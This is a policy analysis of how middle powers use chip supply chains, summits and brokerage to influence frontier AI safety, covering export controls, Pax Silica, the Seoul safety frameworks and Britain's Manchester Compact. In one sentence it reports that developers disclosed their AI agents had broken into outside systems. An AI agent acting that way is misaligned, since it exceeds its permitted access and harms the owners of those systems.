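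Most of the rules apply to those who use AI rather than those who build it. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned how a system is used as what it can do, so authorities usually cannot act until harm has occurred. Many of the jurisdictions have set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these can act on their findings.

The AI Act is only two years old, and other countries may still copy it. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study. Outside the sample, the closest parallels are in the United States, where CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have much in common with the EU's Code. This does not prove that the states copied Europe, because lawmakers in both places could draw on frameworks that companies had already published.

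For now, other middle powers can free ride while the EU bears most of the cost of enforcing safety rules on foreign developers.

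## The record of supply chains: chip equipment, memory and materials as leverage

A developer would lose less by leaving Japan or South Korea than by leaving the EU, so neither country can rely on market access alone to impose safety rules. But American developers cannot build their data centres without products from Japanese, South Korean, Dutch and Taiwanese companies. Each of these places has a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut off buyers.

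### Who makes what, and how quickly others could replace it

A typical Nvidia AI processor depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, using Dutch lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The wafers carry a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, which usually comes from Japan. The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korea, which supply data fast enough to keep it from idling.

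The shares below are rounded industry estimates from about 2025, and the replacement times are rough judgements.

| Input | Main source | Share of world supply | Closest substitute | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% | None | A decade or more |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | About 90% | Samsung, Intel | Three to five years |
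| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 80% | Micron (American) | Two to three years |
| Photoresist | Japan | About 90% | Smaller American, Korean and European producers | One to several years |

Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the world's only provider of EUV machines, which it spent about 17 years and more than €6 billion developing. But the machines' light sources are built in San Diego, and American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, according to Brookings. ASML also sells older machines to China, which provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

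South Korea's position in memory seems weaker because Micron makes the same product, but a new supplier has to pass the buyer's tests. Samsung, which has made memory chips for decades, needed well over a year to get Nvidia's approval for one generation of its high-bandwidth memory. But South Korea relies on American troops, and its two memory companies need American permission to bring advanced equipment into their factories in China. Chips made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025, so halting those exports would quickly hurt its own economy.

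Japan supplies around half the world's silicon wafers and most of its photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV printing. Japan and the Netherlands both sell a lot of equipment to China, but Japan also faces China across a disputed sea, which makes American protection more valuable to Japan.

Taiwan is the hardest supplier to imagine pressuring Washington, because it depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, which began production in late 2024, will also gradually reduce the harm a stoppage in Taiwan would do to the United States.

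A supplier without a monopoly can sometimes hurt a customer faster than a monopolist can. Suppose that chipmakers have 300 EUV machines and expect 48 more in the coming year. If ASML stopped deliveries, they would end the year with 14% fewer machines than planned, and chip output would keep growing for a while from machines already installed. (Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would do damage sooner.) Now suppose that South Korea stopped exporting memory and that Micron raised its own output by half, from 20% to 30% of the original supply. Once stocks ran out, buyers would have only that 30%. Washington would have a year or more to organise a response to the Dutch threat, but perhaps only a few months for the Korean one.

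### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict sales to China

The Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to send an EUV machine to China. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its companies' sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers, so the Biden administration pressed both governments to adopt similar rules. The three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

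Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rules did not name China, and its trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country. In September the Netherlands began controlling exports of its more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These are a generation older than EUV machines, but chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer several times. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its technology out of foreign weapons and avoid long-term dependence on others.

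Neither government opposed the idea of controls for long. The disagreements were about how far the controls should go, whether they should cover servicing of machines already in China, and who should issue the licences. In October 2023, the United States extended its own rules to some slightly older ASML machines. A year later, the Netherlands took over licensing for those machines, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States widened its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries, which had kept control of licensing by adopting much of US policy.

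The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would take away much of that control. It is aimed at allies, whereas earlier proposals dealt with American companies' products. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, for example, would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones in the queue for AI chips. Stanciuc explains that the MATCH Act would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to their equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

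The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch MPs then wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten was also seeking European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and on 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

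All of this is lobbying because the bill leaves the Dutch government little to gain by refusing to adopt the controls. In an ordinary negotiation, ASML would keep its Chinese customers if the government refused. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would keep those sales for at most 150 days, and the government would then lose its say over licences too. The only other option is for ASML to defy the United States, as European companies did when they faced a similar order over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, but it could not do so for long without its American light sources.

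Events in the United States may affect the bill more than the Dutch do, so if Congress softens it, the Dutch may not deserve the credit. Stanciuc reports that the bill gained support in Washington after press reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Industry arguments could also influence Congress. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster.

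### Leverage or entrapment?

The equipment controls are probably middle powers' largest influence so far on frontier AI in either leading state. China cannot buy the machines it needs to make the most advanced chips efficiently, which limits how quickly its developers can scale up. Dutch and Japanese decisions have therefore affected the speed of development, one of the safety choices defined earlier.

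But it is hard to call these controls Dutch or Japanese leverage. Neither government offered to relax them if Chinese developers tested their models more carefully, so the controls gave Beijing no reason to change its safety practices. The idea, the timing and most of the content came from Washington. The United States might also have achieved much the same result by applying its own rules to foreign equipment, as it repeatedly threatened to do. People also disagree about whether slowing China makes AI safer. A larger lead might give American developers time to be careful, or they might use it to move faster.

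Entrapment is a better description, but both countries had their own reasons to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, and Japan's were particularly strong. The 2023 controls therefore look like a shared policy that the United States pushed further and faster than its partners wanted. The MATCH Act would be a clearer case of entrapment, at least for the Netherlands, whose government openly says the restrictions go too far.

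The allies also suffered. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short, and within weeks the Dutch government suspended its order. That dispute concerned corporate governance, but it suggests how China might respond if a Dutch government made demands of Chinese AI companies.

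### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is meant to reduce dependence on China for minerals, chips, energy and other things that AI needs. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

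The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica from the beginning but did not sign at first. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it among the founding members and argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power. The Netherlands formally joined in June 2026, along with Germany, Greece and the European Commission (Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026)). France initially opposed EU membership in the initiative. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business.

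The two-page *Pax Silica Declaration* says its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and calls for cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies. It describes trustworthy AI systems as "essential" but does not commit signatories to testing models, containing them or reporting incidents.

June 2026 was an unusually good test of the promise of access. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had signed six months earlier, but the American order of 12 June cut them off from Anthropic's models along with everyone else. The Commission signed on 25 June, while the order was still in force, but this did not put Europeans among the first to regain access. In September, the White House interrupted Britain's access to new models even though Britain was a founder.

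The wording of Pax Silica commits nobody to anything definite, and the State Department runs it, whereas the Commerce Department issued the June order. Members may also have wanted other things from it, such as help against Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Still, a government that signed in the hope of securing access to frontier models had gained little by the end of the year.

On safety, members may have moved slightly in the other direction. At the June summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and wider access to computing power. It does not mention safety testing or catastrophic risks. The statement has no legal force, and the EU has kept its safety rules, but an American official could cite it against a signatory that proposed strict new ones.

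Ten governments, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and technology security. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, says the declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of limits on exports to China. Some EU members worried that its broad wording could restrict Europe's freedom to regulate. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that the government had committed or spent.

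Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its loose structure does have one advantage for middle powers, since a member could raise AI safety in a working group without breaking any rule. The suppliers of most of the chokepoints already take part, but so does the United States, as it does in the network of safety institutes.

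### Hosting data centres

Countries without a chip industry can offer land, electricity and money. The United Arab Emirates has done this most successfully. According to Chatham House, the country became the first international partner in OpenAI's Stargate project and used its capital, energy and location to gain privileged access to American AI. In return, it gave up much of its ambition to be technologically independent.

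A host country's bargaining power tends to grow once a developer has built there. Before construction, the developer can compare several countries and choose the one with the fewest conditions. Afterwards it has billions of dollars' worth of buildings and equipment under the host's jurisdiction, and the host can raise taxes or tighten rules. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in 1971 and called it the "obsolescing bargain"; his examples included mines and oilfields. Data centres fit the pattern less well, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. If a host abused its position, the developer could install its next generation of chips elsewhere and move much of its computing to another site in the meantime.

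A host could ask for safety terms, such as notice before a very large training run on its territory or the right to inspect security. These would demand little of a developer that already planned similar precautions. But the known conditions have been placed on hosts. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it sought closer ties with American companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. American officials have since attached security requirements to exports of advanced chips to the Gulf. Sellers can evidently insist on a security practice when they can do without the sale and the buyer badly wants the product.

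Hosting a large data centre also has risks, because it is a fixed target and an enemy of the United States may regard one that runs American AI as part of the American war effort. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Such sites will become more attractive targets as militaries depend more on frontier models, and the host could face entrapment in the older, military sense of being drawn into a conflict in which it had no part.

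Governments can also face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in 2026 against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government can use such protests to demand better terms, but the developer may prefer a country with less opposition.

### Why suppliers have not asked for safety

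No supplier in these disputes and agreements made its exports depend on how a developer tests, contains or releases its models. A company might have put such a condition in a private contract without outsiders knowing. But it would be a striking departure for the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to adopt one as public policy.

The Netherlands and Japan, which both hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain, have asked AI developers for safer practices without linking the request to supply. On 9 November 2026 they signed a declaration in Paris with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does not mention chips or chipmaking equipment.

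One reason is that the companies at the chokepoints are several steps removed from the developers who make the safety decisions. ASML sells lithography machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells processors to cloud companies, which rent them to developers such as OpenAI. To punish one careless developer, the Dutch government would have to get each company along this chain to pass on its condition, or else cut off everyone, including careful developers and Taiwan. Korean memory is a step or two closer, but SK Hynix still cannot tell which developer will end up using a particular chip. It would make more sense to make supplies to the whole industry conditional on the American government passing a safety law, but that would turn a commercial condition into a confrontation between allies.

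A threat to halt supplies would also be hard to believe, for much the same reason as in the earlier example of the sole supplier, which stood to lose more by carrying out its threat than the rule was worth. The losses from a halt would fall immediately on a few very large companies, whereas safer AI would benefit the whole world. ASML, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron would all lobby their governments against a halt.

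Japan has tried something similar once. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including some photoresists. Japan officially cited security as the reason. South Korean factories kept running on stocks and alternative sources, and the South Korean government funded domestic production. Some Japanese suppliers lost business permanently. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president had proposed to compensate the victims without requiring Japanese companies to pay. The controls may have contributed to that proposal, but the change of president better explains the timing. Japan did not get a quick result from South Korea despite holding a 90% share of a vital material, and it would have even less reason to expect one from the United States, which it relies on for defence.

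Brookings expects Washington to react to even a modest joint AI project among middle powers. The United States could attach conditions to the processors those countries buy, tighten the terms of their cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage the project, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. A government that withheld memory chips or chipmaking equipment would have to expect at least as strong a reaction.

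The last reason is that these countries care more about securing access to AI models than about influencing safety choices. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, mainly because they make the United States reluctant to cut a country off. Chatham House similarly recommends trading specialised products for guaranteed long-term access to models. South Korea's president took this approach when he promised in July to make his country "irreplaceable". A supplier can probably press only one or two major demands at a time, and after the cut-off in June most governments would put access first.

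## The record of diplomacy: summits, brokerage and the approach to China

A government that is unwilling to withhold chips or memory can still invite the leading AI states to a summit and ask them to sign a pledge. Britain, South Korea, France and India have all done so since 2023. A superpower gives up little by signing, so the summits' influence is better judged by what officials and developers did afterwards.

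### Four summits in three years

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He wanted governments to take the extreme risks of frontier AI seriously and Britain to lead the response. Some foreign governments and British MPs objected to inviting China. Sunak's government invited it anyway, which the British Foreign Policy Group (2023) considered the summit's main achievement. The United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

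American decisions that the Bletchley summit changed are harder to find. Two days before it began, President Biden issued an executive order that made developers report on their largest training runs, and the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers. The United States also announced a safety institute that would work with the one Sunak had announced days earlier, as Quartz reported. The British plan may have hurried the American one, but the United States could not have designed an agency in a few days. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* had predicted that the summit would produce no new international rules but could be an important first step.

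Several developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute this access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access later that year.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers said they hoped to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. France was more interested in investment and in AI for public services, and governments agreed on no thresholds in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that the statement didn't cover national security well enough.

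India used the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, to argue for spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Several developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the summit's declaration.

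| Summit | Governments that signed | United States | China | Main result for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | A shared statement of the risks; promises of early testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | No agreed risk thresholds |
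| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90, including some organisations | Signed | Signed | Promises on usage data and multilingual testing |

The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures, but it relied on voluntary cooperation and placed few demands on frontier developers. A host that wants both leading states to sign may have to leave out any commitment that either would find burdensome. Getting both to sign has probably become harder since Bletchley, because the two countries increasingly promote rival approaches. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes this trend.

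### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, sixteen developers each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

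METR's December 2025 comparison of safety policies gives the best count of how many companies kept the promise to publish one. It lists twelve companies with a published policy, including ten of the sixteen that originally made the promise.

| Original signatories | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
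| Not on METR's list | 6 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia are on the list, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax are not. The list therefore includes twelve of the twenty companies. A looser definition of a safety policy might raise that number.

The three companies that already had frameworks cannot count as successes for Seoul, although Google published its own four days before the summit and may have timed it to coincide. Of the other seven, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, and xAI released a draft. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, so the deadline almost certainly affected the timing.

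It may also have affected whether some of these companies wrote a framework at all. No American law required one at the time, because California's governor had vetoed a bill on the subject in September 2024 and SB 53 did not yet exist. The EU's duties did not apply until August 2025, though companies could anticipate them. The idea of writing frameworks came largely from American researchers and from Anthropic, which published its policy before Bletchley. South Korea and Britain turned what a few companies were already doing into a commitment with a deadline, which is probably the clearest influence of summit diplomacy on developers.

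A published framework does not guarantee safer conduct. xAI's draft framework covered only unspecified future models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this.

The promise to stop has proved the weakest of the companies' commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to halt training in February 2026, arguing that pausing would not help if others carried on. No host government had offered to make every developer stop at the same time, and none penalised the companies that missed the deadline.

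### How a go-between gains influence

Some middle powers hope to gain influence through brokerage, by serving as go-betweens when rivals need them. A broker can carry messages, suggest wording both sides can accept, or check whether each side is keeping its commitments.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies this idea to "technological swing states", which have their own technical ability and enough freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Tran notes that even someone with all of an AI model's files may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Governments therefore rely increasingly on audits, certificates and compulsory disclosure, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials when nobody fully understands how a medicine works. This gives authority to whoever runs a trusted checking process. Since the United States and China cannot easily verify each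 other's claims about AI, they may need a third country to do it.

A simple calculation shows when a broker would make a difference. Suppose that both leading states are considering a slowdown. Each would gain *G* if both slowed down and lose *L* if it slowed down while the other cheated. If *q* is the probability it assigns to the other's keeping its word, it accepts when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

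If *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, each side needs to be at least 67% confident. A broker whose inspections raised confidence from 50% to 80% would make the agreement possible. If each side gained only 2 from a joint slowdown, it would need to be 91% confident, and the same inspections would not be enough. The broker would also be unnecessary if the two sides already trusted each other at 80%. (The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out what a cheater would gain.)

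Brokerage therefore works only if the rivals already want some kind of agreement. It also gives the broker little control over the terms. Singapore, Switzerland and Britain could all offer the same service, so the rivals would replace a broker that demanded too much.

Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India and identifies three strategies. A swing state can delay its commitments to keep access to both sides' technology, align with each side on different issues, or help reconcile the two sides' rules. Delay and selective alignment mainly protect the swing state's own freedom. Helping reconcile the rules could change how the leading states make AI safer, but only if they accept the result.

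### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried to reconcile the two sides mainly through scientists. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and several other countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting paper, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release.

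The paper examines what work competitors could share without giving away an advantage. Aircraft makers, for example, compete on price but still exchange information about accidents. AI developers might similarly share methods for measuring dangerous abilities, whereas sharing a better training method could help a rival build a stronger model.

This is a sensible basis for cooperation, but the participants spoke as experts and did not commit their governments or employers. No developer is known to have changed a test or a release because of the paper. Private groups had been bringing Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so some of this contact would have happened without Singapore.

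Any effect would probably come through people who advise their governments. One of the paper's leading contributors, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government. Risse-Kappen's theory of cross-border coalitions was about democracies. A respected adviser in Beijing might also use foreign support to win an internal argument, though outsiders would rarely see this happen.

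### What leverage does anyone have over China?

China has hardly any allies among the middle powers, so it has little to fear from losing them. A government can ban a Chinese developer, but the ban mainly affects the developer's own app and paid services, because people can still download its open-weight models.

In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. The company revised its privacy policy, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and stopped sending those prompts to a company linked to ByteDance. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April. South Korea had clearly influenced a Chinese developer, but on privacy rather than catastrophic risk, and the changes required little of DeepSeek.

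China's wish for recognition may give middle powers another way to influence its safety choices. It has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and in September 2026 it hosted a training workshop with representatives from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Members and potential members could ask for incident reporting or limits on the release of dangerous models as a condition of taking part. None is known to have done so. Most joined for technology and training, and demanding stricter safety might put those at risk.

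The United States would like partners to stay out of such bodies. When reporters asked about the American draft letter on "duplicative initiatives", the Chinese foreign ministry replied that every country may choose its own partners, as Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reported. If China later objected to a swing state working with American testers, that state could quote this reply.

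Beijing also has its own reasons to worry about AI. On 14 September 2026 it published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the classification of risks and recommends countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The earlier versions came out in September 2024 and September 2025, so the third probably followed a domestic timetable rather than a foreign request.

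Britain has tried to keep talking to Beijing. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, saw AI safety as one of the few subjects on which both countries could gain by cooperating. Security disputes make this harder. In November 2026, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, the Chinese foreign ministry said such claims would damage British credibility on AI safety (Global Times, *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, 2026). A government that tries to mediate while publicly accusing one side will struggle to look neutral, even if the accusation is correct.

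### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to reach an international agreement on AI. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He cited Britain's close alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. The day before, Norway and Finland had launched their own initiative for international control of AI. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Canada (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*).

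On 30 November Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
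- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims correspond to specific safety choices, incident disclosure and outside audit. The first is too general for a developer to work out how strict its containment should be. None of the four limits the speed of development, although Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Leaving out such a limit may make the Compact easier for Washington to accept. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham hopes leaders will sign the Compact in November 2027.

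#### Washington and Beijing

The clearest American objections came before Burnham named the plan. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). American officials made the same case to ministers in North Carolina that day (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). Later that month President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By early November he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they kept the United States well ahead of China, so the American position may be less fixed than it seemed in September.

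China says it supports global rules but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for them. The G20 is a smaller group, so Beijing could agree with all four aims and still refuse to negotiate them there. Politico's analysis of the plan, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, also describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles to the Compact.

G20 declarations need consensus and are not binding, so the United States or China could weaken the text, and neither would have to follow it. Britain could go outside the G20 process and collect signatures from willing countries, but an agreement without the United States and China would leave out the governments that host nearly all frontier developers.

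#### How Britain might pursue it

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. A second Chatham House article, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs to bring the United States and China on board. These approaches can support each other if middle powers first agree on a text and then negotiate with the leading states together, but they conflict if Washington regards the group as a rival bloc.

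The plan resembles Gordon Brown's use of the G20 in 2009 to bring governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. But by then the crisis had already hit the United States, and its government wanted international action. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that international action on AI may also need a crisis, and recommends preparing treaty texts and "red lines" in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. Even if the Compact fails in 2027, its draft could be useful after a serious accident.

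Britain has little to offer or withhold in the meantime. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. A law on testing would give Burnham something to offer, since he could promise to align it with an international standard, but it could also provoke American retaliation before the talks began. Ministers also disagree among themselves. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

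### What Washington and Beijing did themselves

The Trump administration got its own promises from developers before the Compact was named. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

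These promises are also voluntary, but the companies have more reason to keep them than they had in Seoul. In June the American government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, which no summit host could do.

Foreign pressure may have helped a little to bring about the Accord by embarrassing the administration. Burnham had called for global standards a week before the signing, and three days later Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi Jinping sounded more concerned than Trump. However, the administration could hardly have negotiated the Accord from scratch in a week, and Trump had used his own UN speech to reject limits on AI.

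Domestic causes explain it better. American developers had disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into outside systems, and some technology leaders were calling for slower development. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was divided over AI policy. The Accord's content also has an American precedent. In July 2023, before Bletchley, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models internally and externally. The Seoul commitments also include outside review, so the similarity alone does not show where the administration got the idea.

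The leaders of the United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They then set up a bilateral AI dialogue. When a reporter asked whether this meant Beijing was moving away from the UN, China's foreign ministry replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that talks with Washington were also important (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

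Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Rachman judged in The Straits Times that the two sides had agreed on nothing significant.

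"Human control" is also the core principle of Burnham's Compact, but he announced the Compact eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No middle power is known to have carried messages or drafted text for the 2026 talks, whereas Britain took part in the test-ban negotiations.

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing reduce the need for a go-between, but they do not solve verification. If the two ever agree on limits that neither can check alone, they may want inspectors from a third country. The British standards could have an earlier effect if American officials use them when writing the minimum controls due in January. A distinctively British requirement in that text would be much better evidence of influence than another signature on a declaration.

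## Scenario models and coalition proposals: how much leverage could middle powers build?

No middle power has yet made its chips or its diplomatic support conditional on safer AI, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if several did so together. A few writers have tried to work it out from assumptions about how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Their work is most useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and is a poor guide to what a particular government will do. For example, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the United States cut off its allies' access to frontier models in June 2026 because of domestic cybersecurity, and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. A strategist might have predicted the restriction, but as a way to gain power over those allies.

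### Four worlds and the value of a chokepoint

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones. In one future, Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The names of the other three suggest the remaining combinations: Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap), Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap) and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap).

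Chokepoint World assumes that more computing power brings dramatic gains, that developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and that the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. The United States would then have both the motive and the means to keep the best models from foreigners. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are most valuable in futures like this, where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

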